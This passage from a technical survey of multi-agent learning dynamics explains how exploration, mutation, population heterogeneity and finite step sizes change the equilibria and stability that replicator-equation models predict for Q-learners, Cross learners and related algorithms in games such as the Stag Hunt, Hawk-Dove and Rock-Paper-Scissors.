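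### Raising and lowering the temperature

Exploration can remove an equilibrium as well as blur it. When identical Q-learners play the Stag Hunt, a moderate rise in temperature removes the rest point where nearly everyone hunts stag, as it does under the logit protocol.

If x is the probability of Stag, then Stag earns 1.5x and Hare earns 1, so the rest points satisfy

1.5x − 1 = T ln(x/(1 − x))

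The left side is a straight line in x and the right side is an S-shaped curve. At low T they cross three times, and two of those crossings are stable. As T rises, the curve steepens until the upper two crossings merge where the line just touches the curve. Kianercy and Galstyan use this tangency condition to find the critical temperature. Here the slopes match when T = 1.5x(1 − x), and combining this with the original equation gives x ≈ 0.88 and T ≈ 0.16.

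Suppose that everyone starts by hunting stag, and that T rises slowly from zero to 0.17 and then falls again. The probability of Stag at each stage is:

| T | On the way up | On the way down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99% | 0.005% |
| 0.15 | 94% | 0.1% |
| 0.16 | 89% | 0.2% |
| 0.17 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At T = 0.17, the only remaining rest point is the one where nearly everyone hunts hare. When T returns to 0.10, the mostly-Stag rest point exists again, but a population needs more than about 73 per cent Stag to reach it, and this population has almost none.

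A much higher temperature wouldn't help either. When x is between one half and two-thirds, the left side of the equation is negative and the right side is positive, so there are no rest points in that range at any temperature. At very high temperatures the population plays Stag slightly less than half the time, and as the temperature falls it can only follow the lower branch of rest points to Hare.

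Leonardos and Piliouras prove a general version for two players with two actions who agree on which equilibrium is better. If even one of them explores enough and then stops, both end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action does better against an opponent who flips a coin. In the Stag Hunt, Stag earns 0.75 against such an opponent and Hare earns 1, so Hare is risk-dominant. If a stag were worth 3 instead of 1.5, Stag would earn 1.5 and be risk-dominant. Exploration would then move a population stuck on Hare to Stag once T passed about 0.32.

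A burst of exploration can therefore help or harm. Leonardos and Piliouras show that, for any factor, however large, temporary exploration multiplies the agents' eventual payoffs by at least that factor in some game and divides them by at least that factor in another. If the players disagree about which equilibrium is better, the outcome also depends on when and how strongly each explores.

Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, turn this into a policy proposal. They consider a population whose members keep using a wasteful technology because everyone else does. Scaling down all payoffs has the same effect on the rest points as raising T, so a temporary tax on both technologies could tip the population towards the better one without favouring it. In their illustration, use of the wasteful technology drops from 69 to 15 per cent as the tax passes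 the critical level, and keeps falling after the tax ends.

The same tax could do harm in the Stag Hunt. With T = 0.1, taking 40 per cent of every payoff raises the effective temperature to 0.167, which is enough to end stag hunting permanently. Both predictions assume that people choose less carefully when less is at stake. If they judge payoffs relative to what they usually earn, they may soon adjust to the tax and choose as carefully as before.

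### Actions the agent doesn't play

The derivation assumes that the agent updates every Q-value continuously, but a standard Q-learner updates only the Q-value of the action it has just played. It plays action i with probability xᵢ, so on average Qᵢ changes at a rate of αxᵢ(fᵢ − Qᵢ). Because of the extra factor xᵢ, which also slows policy gradient, estimates for rarely played actions become outdated.

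It can even move the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose that the reward is 1 for A and 0.9 for B, and that an inexperienced agent with T = 0.1 values them at 0.08 and 0.30. The agent therefore plays A about 10 per cent of the time. According to the equation, A's value rises at 0.92α and B's at 0.6α, so A becomes more likely. In practice, A's value rises at only 0.092α on average and B's at 0.54α, so A becomes less likely even though its reward is higher. The probability of A recovers only once B's value has almost stopped rising.

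Sato and Crutchfield avoid the problem by assuming that agents play many rounds between updates. An agent that plays a thousand rounds with a fixed policy and then updates each Q-value once, using that action's average payoff, follows the equation much more closely.

In 2010, Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls solved the problem by changing the algorithm instead of the equation. According to Hu and colleagues, Kaisers and Tuyls preferred the behaviour that the equation predicts to what Q-learners actually do. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning, or FAQ-learning, multiplies the learning rate by β/xᵢ, where β is a small constant. If an agent plays an action half as often, each update to the action's value is twice as large, so the average rate of change doesn't depend on how often the action is played. In the example above, with β = 0.05, the value of A rises at an average rate of 0.046α and that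 of B at 0.03α. Both are 5 per cent of the rates in the equation, so the policy follows the predicted path at a twentieth of the speed.

The multiplier can't exceed 1. Without this cap, an agent with α = 0.1 that played an action with a probability of 0.001 would overshoot the payoff it had just received by a factor of several. The price is that the correction is incomplete for actions rarer than β. (In populations whose members start with different Q-values, the equation can fail for further reasons.)

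### Learning with a real mutation term

Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, approach the problem from the other side. They start from the replicator-mutator equation and construct a learning rule that provably follows it. Their rule needs no Q-values. It is Cross learning with a small pull towards a fixed policy c. After playing action i and receiving payoff u, the agent makes these changes:

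xᵢ → xᵢ + αu(1 − xᵢ) + αM(cᵢ − xᵢ)

xⱼ → xⱼ − αuxⱼ + αM(cⱼ − xⱼ) for every other action j

Payoffs must not be negative, and adding a constant to all of them can ensure this. The value of α must also be small enough to keep the probabilities valid.

With M = 0.05 and c at one half, the pull makes the expected path of the Cross learner that gets a reward of 0.9 from A and 0.3 from B settle at 96 per cent A instead of approaching 100. It also prevents the agent from getting stuck on B, as a plain Cross learner can. Playing B repeatedly moves the probability of A towards 7 per cent instead of zero, so the agent is certain to try A again eventually.

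Bauer and colleagues prove that, over any fixed length of time, the agents' policies converge to the solution of the replicator-mutator equation as α shrinks. This extends Börgers and Sarin's result for the Cross rule. The proof accounts for the randomness of individual actions and payoffs, while many analyses of Q-learning avoid this randomness by working with expected payoffs.

A result for a fixed length of time doesn't cover the long run, so Bauer and colleagues combine it with the equation's stability. They consider stable games, in which a shift of play towards some actions never raises their payoff relative to the actions that become less common. Hawk-Dove within one population is stable, since Hawk does worse as Hawks become more common, and so is every two-player zero-sum game, but the Stag Hunt is not. The proof adds the rarity bonus Mcᵢ/xᵢ to the payoffs of a stable game. Because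 the bonus shrinks as an action becomes more common, the resulting game has a single equilibrium, which play approaches from every starting point. As M shrinks, this equilibrium approaches the Nash equilibria of the original game.

It follows that, for any region around the Nash equilibria, however small, some values of M and α make the learners certain to enter the region and return to it infinitely often. They may still leave it between visits. A smaller M brings them closer to equilibrium, but they take longer to get there.

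The guarantee matters most for mixed equilibria. Cross learners can't settle on one, and under the replicator equation for separate players, a fully mixed equilibrium never attracts the policies around it. Bauer and colleagues had already shown that mutation can make such an equilibrium attract nearby policies.

They tested the rule in games where every player learns in the same way, and compared it with three others. The first was FAQ-learning with T = 0.05. The second was WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast, policy hill-climbing"), in which an agent adjusts its policy slowly when it is doing better than its past average policy would and quickly when it is doing worse. The third was their own variant, which includes the mutation bonus in the Q-values and then chooses by softmax. They have no proof for this variant.

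| Game | Mutation-bias learning | Softmax variant | FAQ-learning | WoLF-PHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Converges | Converges | Converges | Converges |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors, 3 actions | Converges | Converges | Converges | Converges |
| The same with 5 actions | Converges | Converges | Some runs fail | Converges |
| The same with 9 actions | Converges | Some runs fail | Some runs fail | Fails |
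| Matching pennies, 3 players | Cycles | Cycles | Cycles | Cycles |

"Converges" here means that the policies came close to the Nash equilibrium and stayed near it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has a strict equilibrium, all four rules learned to defect, though the two with mutation still cooperated with a small probability.

The rule with the proof was the slowest in the easy games. It took about 500,000 rounds in matching pennies with unequal stakes, where FAQ-learning was about 1.45 times as fast and the softmax variant twice as fast. But the rule with the proof was the only one of the four that still worked with nine actions, where it needed about 900,000 rounds. WoLF-PHC seemed to get stuck at policies that gave at least one action a probability near zero.

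The nine-action game isn't fundamentally different from the three-action version, so it is hard to foresee that the other rules would struggle with it. Random steps are a plausible cause. Softmax can turn a modest change in a Q-value into a large change in the policy, especially at a temperature as low as 0.05, and an equation for small average steps doesn't capture that. Bauer and colleagues accept that the three rules that failed might succeed with other parameters. Mutation-bias learning has the advantage of a proof that a smaller α always brings it closer to its equation, so users know which parameter to adjust.

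The equation also explains the failure with three players. In that game, the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. For small M, solutions of the replicator-mutator equation themselves move away from the equilibrium, so no choice of learning rate would help.

### Games whose state changes

In all these games, the payoff matrix stays the same from round to round. In a stochastic game, the players' actions can also change the state of their environment, which in turn determines the next payoffs. For instance, fishing crews that overfish face a smaller stock the following year. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, from January 2026, extends the selection-mutation equation to this setting.

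Its agents are actor-critic learners, which keep Q-values (the critic) and a separate policy (the actor). The Q-values now include future payoffs, with each further round counting γ times as much as the one before. If the critic learns much faster than the actor, the Q-values become accurate before the policy changes noticeably. The policy in each state then follows the equation for Q-learning, with these long-run values in place of fᵢ. This also removes the problem of rarely played actions, because their Q-values have time to become accurate. However, the actor must learn very slowly. In the paper's simulations of matching pennies, its learning rate is one hundred-thousandth of the critic's.

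That game has two states. Player 1 wins by matching in one state and by differing in the other, and the state switches whenever player 1 plays heads. With γ = 0.95 and no exploration, the policies move chaotically, and paths that start 0.001 apart soon differ greatly. With T = 0.1, the policies reached the equilibrium from all ten randomly chosen starting points. At that equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time in each state. The paper proves that an equilibrium attracts nearby policies exactly when T exceeds the fastest rate at which small deviations from it would grow without exploration.

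The other example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5. If both cooperate, they stay in a prosperous state. Any defection sends them to a degraded state where both earn nothing and have a 5 per cent chance of recovering in each round. With γ = 0.9 and T = 0.5, about half of the starting policies lead to cooperation and the rest to defection. At T = 1.5, the defecting equilibrium disappears and every starting policy leads to cooperation. At T = 3 and above, the agents choose so randomly that cooperation weakens.

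This is the same kind of sudden change as in the Stag Hunt, except that here exploration removes the worse equilibrium. The coin-flip comparison, in which both players cooperate half the time, suggests why. With γ = 0.9, cooperating in the prosperous state is worth about 0.1 more than defecting, because the chance of staying in that state outweighs the immediate loss in payoff. With γ = 0.5, defecting is worth about 0.44 more, so a period of heavy exploration would leave these impatient players defecting.

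## Why a population of learners differs from a single learner

The replicator equation describes a large population of animals that each play one fixed action, and for a while it also describes a single Cross learner. It describes a large population of Cross learners if they all have the same policy. If their policies differ, the population changes more slowly than the equation predicts, and with three or more actions it can end up at a different equilibrium.

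### A population that acts like one learner

Suppose each member of a population plays one fixed action. Picking a member at random and observing its action is then the same as drawing an action from a policy in which each action's probability is the share of members who play it. Bouteiller and colleagues call this population-policy equivalence. It lets a modeller treat the population as one agent and the population's evolution as that agent's learning. *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games* (2018) also treats evolution and learning as equivalent, because the same equations govern both.

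*The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2024) derives the imaginary agent's learning rule. If members copy others by imitation of success, the rule is Cross learning, except that the agent takes the expected step each time instead of a random one.

Soma and colleagues' main example is a simplified model of how honeybees choose a nest site. Each scout inspects a site and then advertises it with a dance, which lasts longer the better the site seemed. Other scouts adopt the first site they see advertised, without comparing it with their own. Soma and colleagues prove that each bee changes the share of scouts favoring each site in the same way that one payoff changes a Cross learner's policy, except that the step is divided by the average payoff. For a swarm of N scouts, the learning rate is 1/N. Adding up the effects of all the bees gives Maynard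 Smith's adjusted replicator equation.

The swarm in this model usually finds the best site because it samples many sites at once, even though no single bee works out which site is best. In simulations with ten sites and noisy inspections, 500 scouts were enough to follow the equation closely and settle on the best site, while swarms with too few scouts often settled on a worse one. The swarm also agreed on a site sooner than when each bee learned individually by the corresponding rule.

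Soma and colleagues note that their derivations don't cover populations whose members learn for themselves. Each member of such a population has its own policy, and the population shares no longer determine how the population changes next.

### Learning within agents and selection between them

With two actions, A and B, a short calculation shows what the shares leave out. Let p be the probability that a particular agent plays A, and let x be the average of p over the population. If the population is large, x is also A's share of current play. Every agent faces the same population, so the payoff gap g = f_A − f_B is the same for all of them. Each Cross learner then follows its own replicator equation:

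dp/dt = p(1 − p)g

The average policy changes at the average of these rates, which is g times the average of p − p². The average of p is x. The average of p² is x² + V, where V is the variance of p across agents, a measure of how much their policies differ. So

dx/dt = g[x(1 − x) − V]

The replicator equation for the population would be x(1 − x)g. Differences between agents therefore always slow the population down. In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020) express the same result as an integral and observe that the average changes fastest when most agents have no strong preference for either action.

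Inherited policies give the opposite result. Suppose that animals inherit a value of p, which may be a mixture, and keep it for life. An animal with policy p earns f_B + pg and the average animal earns f_B + xg, so the share of animals with policy p grows at a rate of (p − x)g. The average policy then changes at g times the average of p(p − x), which is

dx/dt = gV

Selection therefore needs differences between individuals, while Cross learning needs each individual to try both actions. The two rates add up to x(1 − x)g, the replicator rate. In all four populations below, half of current play is A, and the numbers are what the payoff gap is multiplied by to give the speed of change:

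| Policies in the population | Variance | Cross learners | Inherited policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays A with probability 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half with 0.25, half with 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| Half with 0.05, half with 0.95 | 0.2025 | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |
| Half never play A, half always do | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A population in which every learner plays A half the time has the same overall shares of A and B as one split evenly between learners who play A with probability 0.05 and learners who play it with probability 0.95. But when the payoffs favour one action, the first population responds more than five times as fast as the second.

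In Hawk-Dove, reproduction shifts a population split equally between pure Hawks and pure Doves away from Hawk, as the replicator equation predicts. Cross learners in the same state don't change, even though half of them would do better by switching, because those who always play Hawk never learn Dove's payoff. Hu and colleagues note that Cross learners have countless such steady states, in which every agent is committed to one action or the other, whatever the rewards.

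### Following the whole distribution

Knowing x and V is enough to find how fast the population is moving now, but V also changes, at a rate that depends on further details of the distribution. Following the whole distribution solves this problem. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, did this for Cross learners with what they call the replicator continuity equation.

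Imagine the agents spread along a line from p = 0 to p = 1, with density ρ(p, t) at each point. Every agent moves along the line at speed v(p) = p(1 − p)g. The number of agents in a narrow band of the line can change only because agents cross its edges. They enter at one edge at a rate of ρv and leave at the other at whatever value ρv has there. The density in the band therefore falls when more agents leave than enter:

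∂ρ/∂t = −∂(ρv)/∂p

The payoff gap g depends on the average of p, so the distribution determines how fast each part of it moves. If all agents start with the same policy, their policies stay identical as they change, and the equation reduces to the replicator equation.

Physicists use equations of this form for fluids and other quantities that flow without being created or destroyed. A learning agent that goes from playing A 5 per cent of the time to 95 per cent has to pass through every policy in between. But when a Dove's chick replaces a dead Hawk, or a Hawk copies a Dove, one member of the population jumps straight from one end of the line to the other.

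For Cross learners with two actions, differences in policy can be permanent. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of an agent's odds of playing A, p/(1 − p), changes at the same rate g for every agent, so the differences between agents' log-odds stay constant. Suppose that half the agents in Hawk-Dove start by playing Hawk 95 per cent of the time and the other half 5 per cent. Hawk's share of play settles at one-third, as the replicator equation predicts, but the first group still plays Hawk about 66 per cent of the time and the second about 0.5 per cent. After a small disturbance, this population returns to one-third at about half the speed of a population of identical agents. Lahkar and Seymour give an example of a two-action game where such differences persist while the average converges to a mixed equilibrium.

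With two actions, variance can slow or stop Cross learners, but it can't reverse their direction, because V is never larger than x(1 − x). In the Stag Hunt, for example, a population of Cross learners with 60 per cent of play on Stag moves towards Hare, if it moves at all. With three actions, the variance of the initial policies can also change which equilibrium the population reaches, as Lahkar and Seymour showed for coordination games, in which players do best by choosing the same action.

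A population of learners differs from a single learner because learning moves probability between two actions only in agents that play both. Averaged over the population, the net flow of probability from B to A is f_A − f_B, the difference in their payoffs, times the average product of an agent's probabilities of playing A and B. Suppose two players get 1 if they choose the same action out of A, B and C, and 0 otherwise, so that each action's payoff equals its share of play. Current play is 40 per cent A, 35 per cent B and 25 per cent C. If every agent has that policy, A has the highest payoff and all agents converge to it.

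Now suppose the learning rule and the initial shares of play are the same, but 40 per cent of agents play A almost always, while the rest almost never play A and divide their play between B and C in the ratio 35 to 25. B has a higher payoff than C, so the second group moves to B. B's share of play rises towards 60 per cent, and once it passes 40 per cent, B also has a higher payoff than A. The first group rarely tries B, so it changes slowly, but it too eventually moves to B.

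Lahkar and Seymour later extended the Cross rule to negative payoffs. In *The dynamics of generalized reinforcement learning* (2014), they showed that the extended rule makes play in Rock-Paper-Scissors converge to the mixed rest point from nearby states, whereas the replicator equation keeps it circling in the standard game.

### A general equation and its assumptions

The same reasoning works for other learning rules. In 2020, Hu and colleagues proved a general version that describes each agent by its "critical parameters", the numbers that its learning rule updates. These are action probabilities for a Cross learner and can be Q-values for a Q-learner. If one agent's parameters follow a known differential equation, the density of the population follows a continuity equation whose velocity is given by that differential equation. The population can then be described by this single equation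 instead of a separate one for each agent.

The proof starts from a master equation, which counts all moves into a given set of parameters and subtracts all moves out of it. This equation allows jumps of any length. Hu and colleagues then insert the learning rule, which moves each agent to one particular neighbouring point, and obtain the continuity equation.

The theorem assumes infinitely many agents, all using the same learning rule with the same settings, such as learning rate and exploration temperature. Apart from their rewards, all agents must have the same information. The rule must also be smooth, and two agents with the same parameters must receive the same reward. Hu and colleagues warn against applying the equation to populations with different kinds of agents, or to structured populations, where agents don't meet at random.

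Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) tracks the joint distribution of strategies and learning rates, which allows learning rates to differ between agents. Even if strategies and learning rates are unrelated at first, they become correlated because fast learners change their strategies more at each step.

The assumption about rewards obscures a more serious problem for Cross learners, which is that two agents with p = 0.5 can easily play different actions in the same round, and the Cross rule then moves their values of p apart. The continuity equation omits this effect because it follows the expected step, so it has a drift term but no diffusion term. Over a fixed length of time, the resulting error disappears as the learning rate shrinks, but it accumulates over longer periods.

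Suppose that a population of Cross learners all start at p = 0.5 and that both actions always pay 0.5. If u is the payoff and α the learning rate, the average of p(1 − p) falls by a fraction α²u² each round. With α = 0.1, it halves about every 277 rounds, and with α = 0.01 about every 28,000. The population's average p stays at one-half while its members gradually commit to one action or the other. If the payoffs later change, the population will respond much more slowly than it would have at the start. The replicator equation therefore becomes less accurate for initially identical Cross learners the longer they play.

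To test the theorem, Hu and colleagues compared its predictions with simulations of 1,000 agents, averaged over 100 runs. The agents used Cross learning, Q-learning or a form of gradient ascent in which they know each action's payoff. The equation matched the average behaviour well for all three rules, in five versions of three games. One of the games was the El Farol bar game, where going out is worthwhile only if the bar isn't too crowded. The equation still matched the simulations when the crowding threshold dropped from 60 to 20 per cent partway through and later rose to 50.

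### When every run contradicts the replicator model

Q-learners add a complication, because we can't infer everything that affects an agent's learning from its policy. In 2022, Hu and colleagues tested how badly the replicator model with an entropy term can fail for a population of Q-learners. They again ran 100 simulations of 1,000 agents for each comparison, and used the results as the ground truth for judging the model.

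In the public goods game, defectors earn 1.5x and cooperators earn 1.5x − 0.5, where x is now the share of cooperators, so defectors always earn more. All agents started with the same Q-value of 4 for each action, and the model still predicted the wrong speed of learning.

It got the outcome wrong in a game about choosing between two kinds of computer, each more attractive the more people use it. If x is the share of agents choosing Mac, the payoffs are:

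| | Mac | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Up to step 10 | 0.5 + x | 1 − 1.5x |
| After step 10 | 0.5 + x | 1.5 − x |

At first, Mac gives a higher payoff than Windows if more than 20 per cent of the population chooses it. After step 10, this threshold rises to 50 per cent. The agents had a learning rate of 0.1 and an exploration temperature of T = 1/3, and their initial Q-values varied around −0.5 for Mac and 0 for Windows. With these values, about 23 per cent of initial choices were Mac, just enough to give it the higher payoff.

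The replicator model predicted that the population would quickly move to Mac. In all 100 runs it moved to Windows.

The replicator model overestimates how quickly Mac spreads, and because of the change at step 10, it also predicts the wrong outcome. Starting from 23 per cent, the model puts Mac at about 67 per cent by step 10, comfortably above the new threshold. The simulated agents hadn't reached that threshold by then, and Windows had the advantage from that point on.

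Hu and colleagues trace the error to two simplifications. One is that the model treats agents with the same policy as identical, although their Q-values may differ and the same payoff can then move their policies in opposite directions. Softmax depends only on the difference between Q-values, so an agent with Q-values of −0.5 for Mac and 0 for Windows has the same policy as one with 0.5 and 1. Both choose Mac about 18 per cent of the time. Suppose both choose Windows and receive 0.7. This is more than the first agent's Q-value for Windows, so that Q-value rises to 0.07 and the agent's probability of choosing Mac falls to 15 per cent. It is less than the second agent's Q-value for Windows, so that Q-value falls to 0.97 and the agent's probability of choosing Mac rises to nearly 20 per cent.

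The model also simplifies learning by updating every Q-value at each step, not just the one for the action played. At the start, Mac has a payoff of 0.73 and Windows 0.655. But an agent with the average starting values chooses Windows 82 per cent of the time, so its value for Windows rises by about 0.054 per step and its value for Mac by only 0.022, which makes it less likely to choose Mac even though Mac has the higher payoff.

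Their own model avoids both simplifications by following the distribution of Q-values instead of policies. With two actions, each agent is a point on a plane, and its value for action j moves at the speed

αpⱼ(q)(Rⱼ − qⱼ)

where q is the agent's pair of Q-values, pⱼ(q) is the probability that it plays action j, and Rⱼ is what that action currently pays. The continuity equation for this flow generalises one that Hu, Leung and Leung, in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games*, had derived for agents that play two-player games with each other.

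The continuity equation also correctly predicted a temporary fall in Mac's share that a simple account of critical mass would miss. The simulations used a version of the computer game whose payoffs don't change at step 10, with a learning rate of 0.05. About a quarter of the agents initially chose Mac, more than the 20 per cent it needs to grow, but its share fell for about 50 steps before recovering. The replicator model predicted immediate growth. From their equation, Hu and colleagues suspected that the fall happened because the agents explored too little, and when they made the agents explore more, it disappeared.

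The population recovered because, with these payoffs and T = 1/3, the only rest point is one where more than 99 per cent of play is Mac. Slow learning could therefore only delay the recovery. In the version where the payoffs change, the delay was enough to change the outcome.

### When the replicator model is still right

Hu and colleagues say the replicator model is accurate when agents in effect update all their Q-values together, either by playing many rounds between updates or by using frequency-adjusted Q-learning.

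That makes the equation right for each agent, but it applies to the average of a varied population only if the agents start out alike or enough time has passed for their differences to fade. Otherwise, the average of the agents' rates of change generally differs from the rate at their average policy, for the same reason as with Cross learners. Cross learners keep their initial differences, but Q-learners gradually lose theirs. If Q-learners update all values together, the differences between their Q-values shrink by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 1/α rounds. With α = 0.1, initial differences have mostly gone after thirty rounds.

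Hu and colleagues expect the continuity equation to work for populations of at least several hundred agents and to be less reliable for a few dozen. The equation also needs a smooth distribution of Q-values, so it may work poorly for a population with a few sharply separated groups. (If all agents are identical, it reduces to one ordinary differential equation per action.) The model covers one population of similar agents in a game whose state doesn't change, and it doesn't include a network of who meets whom.

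### Learners on networks that change their environment

*An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Hua and Liu, September 2026) adds a network and a changing environment. Its Q-learners play only with their neighbours and share a resource, such as a fishery, whose level runs from 0 to 1. Cooperation restores the resource and defection depletes it. The resource level in turn changes the payoffs, from a game in which cooperating always gives the higher payoff to a Prisoner's Dilemma, or the reverse.

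To keep the equations manageable, Wang and colleagues used a mean-field approximation, which treats each neighbour as if it chose its action according to the population's average policy. They compared this approximation with simulations on four kinds of network: one where every agent has the same number of neighbours, one with random links, one where a few agents have very many links, and one where agents link to those nearby. The typical error in the cooperation rate and the resource level was on the order of 0.01, and it generally shrank with more agents and more neighbours. The fit was visibly worse on the network where agents link to those nearby, probably because neighbours there influence one another's neighbours.

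The outcome can depend on agents' initial beliefs and how much of the resource is left. When a healthy resource makes cooperation worthwhile, a population that starts with little cooperation and a poor resource depletes it completely. Starting with more cooperation or more of the resource can lead to high cooperation and a full resource. In the main setting studied, the resource grows whenever more than a third of play is cooperative, but populations with the worst starting conditions still deplete it.

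The outcome also depends on how quickly the environment responds. Wang and colleagues studied the opposite feedback, in which scarcity favors cooperation, so learning should help save the resource. If the resource responds quickly and few agents cooperate at first, it can fall to zero in a single round, before anyone has learned much. The agents then learn to cooperate, but in this model an exhausted resource never recovers. If the resource responds more slowly, the agents have time to adapt and it settles at an intermediate level.

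Wang and colleagues simplify their model in a way that discards some of what the earlier continuity equation captured. Every agent revises its value for an action at a rate set by the population's average probability of playing that action, instead of the agent's own probability. In a population where half of play is cooperative, an agent that cooperates only 5 per cent of the time would revise its value for cooperation ten times too fast. The small errors in their tests suggest that the simplification had little effect on accuracy in the cases they tried. A population split between committed cooperators and committed defectors would be a harder test.

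## Stability, cycles and chaos under learning

Differences between learners can determine which equilibrium a population reaches, but the population may not reach one. Theorems about the replicator equation address whether it does, but they describe smooth change under one rule, whereas learners take finite steps, receive payoffs that vary by chance and often follow other rules. The table lists four of these theorems and how far each holds for learners. The exponential learners in the table can see the payoff every action would have given.

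| Theorem for the replicator equation | Finite steps | Random payoffs | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rest points are Nash equilibria | Holds for exponential learners | Cross learners can get stuck elsewhere | Q-learners rest at softmax responses |
| Strict equilibria attract nearby play | Holds | Holds with high probability if steps are small | Q-learners settle close by if T is low |
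| Strictly dominated actions die out | Holds for exponential learners | Cross learners can get stuck on one | Fails under some protocols |
| In two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, average play approaches equilibrium | Holds approximately for exponential learners | Fails for Cross learners once they get stuck | Holds for many rules that add up payoffs |

### What carries over

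Mertikopoulos and Sandholm proved continuous-time versions of all four theorems for exponential learners and for learners that replace softmax with a rule based on another penalty.

The theorem about dominated actions is the most robust for agents that know all the payoffs. An action is strictly dominated if some other policy pays more whatever the other players do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is strictly dominated because defecting pays at least 1 more in every round. An exponential learner with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore multiplies its odds of cooperating by at most e^(−0.1) per round, so after 100 rounds the odds are less than a twenty-thousandth of their initial value. This bound holds however the opponent learns and whatever actions it chooses.

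Strict equilibria remain stable under finite steps for a similar reason. Near a strict equilibrium, the equilibrium action has the highest payoff, so each step increases its lead. Random payoffs weaken this result, because a few unlucky encounters can push a learner out of the region where that action is best. For example, a learner who usually hunts stag may meet several hare hunters in a row and stop hunting stag.

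An exponential learner cannot converge to a state that isn't a Nash equilibrium. If it did, some action would keep earning a higher payoff than one the agent was using, and the gap between their scores would grow until the agent abandoned the worse one. But a finite step size can make a Nash equilibrium unstable.

The result about averages follows from a short argument. In a two-player game, the gap between an agent's scores for two actions after a long time is roughly the elapsed time multiplied by the gap between those actions' payoffs against the opponent's average policy. If the score gap stays bounded, the payoff gap must shrink to zero, so every action does equally well against that average policy. When this is true for both players, their average policies form an equilibrium, even if neither player ever plays its average policy.

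### Rock-Paper-Scissors with finite steps

Under the continuous replicator equation, the product of the three strategies' shares in Rock-Paper-Scissors stays constant, and the population circles the equilibrium on a closed loop. If the population is instead updated in discrete steps, however small, its path no longer closes.

Let r, p and s be the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors. Their payoffs are s − p, r − s and p − r, and the average payoff is zero. With a step size δ below 1, the replicator equation becomes

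r → r[1 + δ(s − p)]

p → p[1 + δ(r − s)]

s → s[1 + δ(p − r)]

One step therefore multiplies the product rps by

[1 + δ(s − p)] × [1 + δ(r − s)] × [1 + δ(p − r)]

The three payoffs add up to zero, so these three factors average 1. They are also positive, because no payoff is below −1. The product of positive numbers that average 1 is less than 1 unless they all equal 1, which happens here only when all three payoffs are zero, meaning r = p = s. So from any other state with all three actions present, each step makes rps smaller.

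We still have to show that rps shrinks to zero. Suppose it levelled off at some positive value L. The population would then keep returning close to some state whose product is exactly L. That state can't be the equilibrium, which has the largest possible product, 1/27. A step from it would therefore take the product below L, and by continuity so would a step from any state close enough to it. This contradicts the assumption that the product never falls below L. So rps approaches zero, and play drifts to the edge, where at least one action is almost absent.

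The drift is slow at first. With shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and δ = 0.1, the factors are 0.99, 1.015 and 0.995, so the product falls by less than 0.02 per cent. Near the equilibrium, the distance from it doubles about every 417 steps, or roughly four loops. A smaller step slows the drift but doesn't prevent it. With δ = 0.01, doubling takes about 41,600 steps, or 38 loops.

Exponential learning with finite steps has the same problem. Garrido-Merchán simulated two exponential learners with a learning rate of 0.1, both starting close to the equilibrium. After 2,000 rounds, the first player's probability of Rock had fallen from 0.40 to 0.138, and a standard measure of the pair's distance from equilibrium had risen from 0.036 to 1.2. In a single population, the average reward stays at zero, so a chart of rewards would look as if learning had finished. Garrido-Merchán recommends measuring how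 much a player could gain by switching to a best reply, which reveals the drift.

For the finite-step equation with δ = 0.1, the long-run average shares of the three actions differ by at most about 11 percentage points, even as the shares themselves swing from one edge to another. This follows from a bound on how far any action's share can grow.

One remedy is the extragradient method, in which each agent takes a trial step, computes its payoff gradient at the new point, and then uses that gradient to step from where it started. Garrido-Merchán compares this method with ordinary gradient learning in a simple zero-sum game where the two players' adjustments circle an equilibrium. Over 200 steps of size 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grows from 1.41 to 3.83 under ordinary gradient learning but falls to 0.52 under the extragradient method.

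### Why separate learners can't settle on a mixture

When each player learns separately, the plain replicator equation can't draw play towards a fully mixed equilibrium, even with infinitely small steps. Take two agents who always play Hawk-Dove with each other, and let x and y be their probabilities of playing Hawk. Instead of the probabilities, follow their log-odds, u = ln(x/(1 − x)) and v = ln(y/(1 − y)). The equations become

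du/dt = 1 − 3y

dv/dt = 1 − 3x

The speed of u depends only on the second agent's policy, and the speed of v only on the first agent's. Because neither coordinate affects its own speed, a small patch of starting points in the plane with axes u and v keeps the same area as it moves. The patch can stretch in one direction while narrowing in the other, as it does here, or rotate, as in matching pennies. An equilibrium that attracted all nearby play would have to shrink the patch to a point.

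The argument works for any number of players and actions, with volume in place of area, because an agent's own policy never changes the payoffs of its actions. It does not apply to a single population, because the members' play determines the payoffs they all face. The log-odds of Hawk therefore change at the rate 1 − 3x, which pulls the share playing Hawk back to one-third.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm note that, with separate players, only strict equilibria attract. Mutation or exploration can remove this restriction because it adds a pull that depends on the agent's own policy. Bauer and colleagues showed this for mutation.

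### Chaos

Some learners' play never settles down or repeats. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different play, so long-range prediction fails even though the learning rule involves no randomness.

Under the continuous replicator equation, whether a single population can behave chaotically depends on the number of actions. With two actions, the population can only move along a line. Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, credit the philosopher Brian Skyrms with showing that three actions are still too few and with finding chaotic examples with four.

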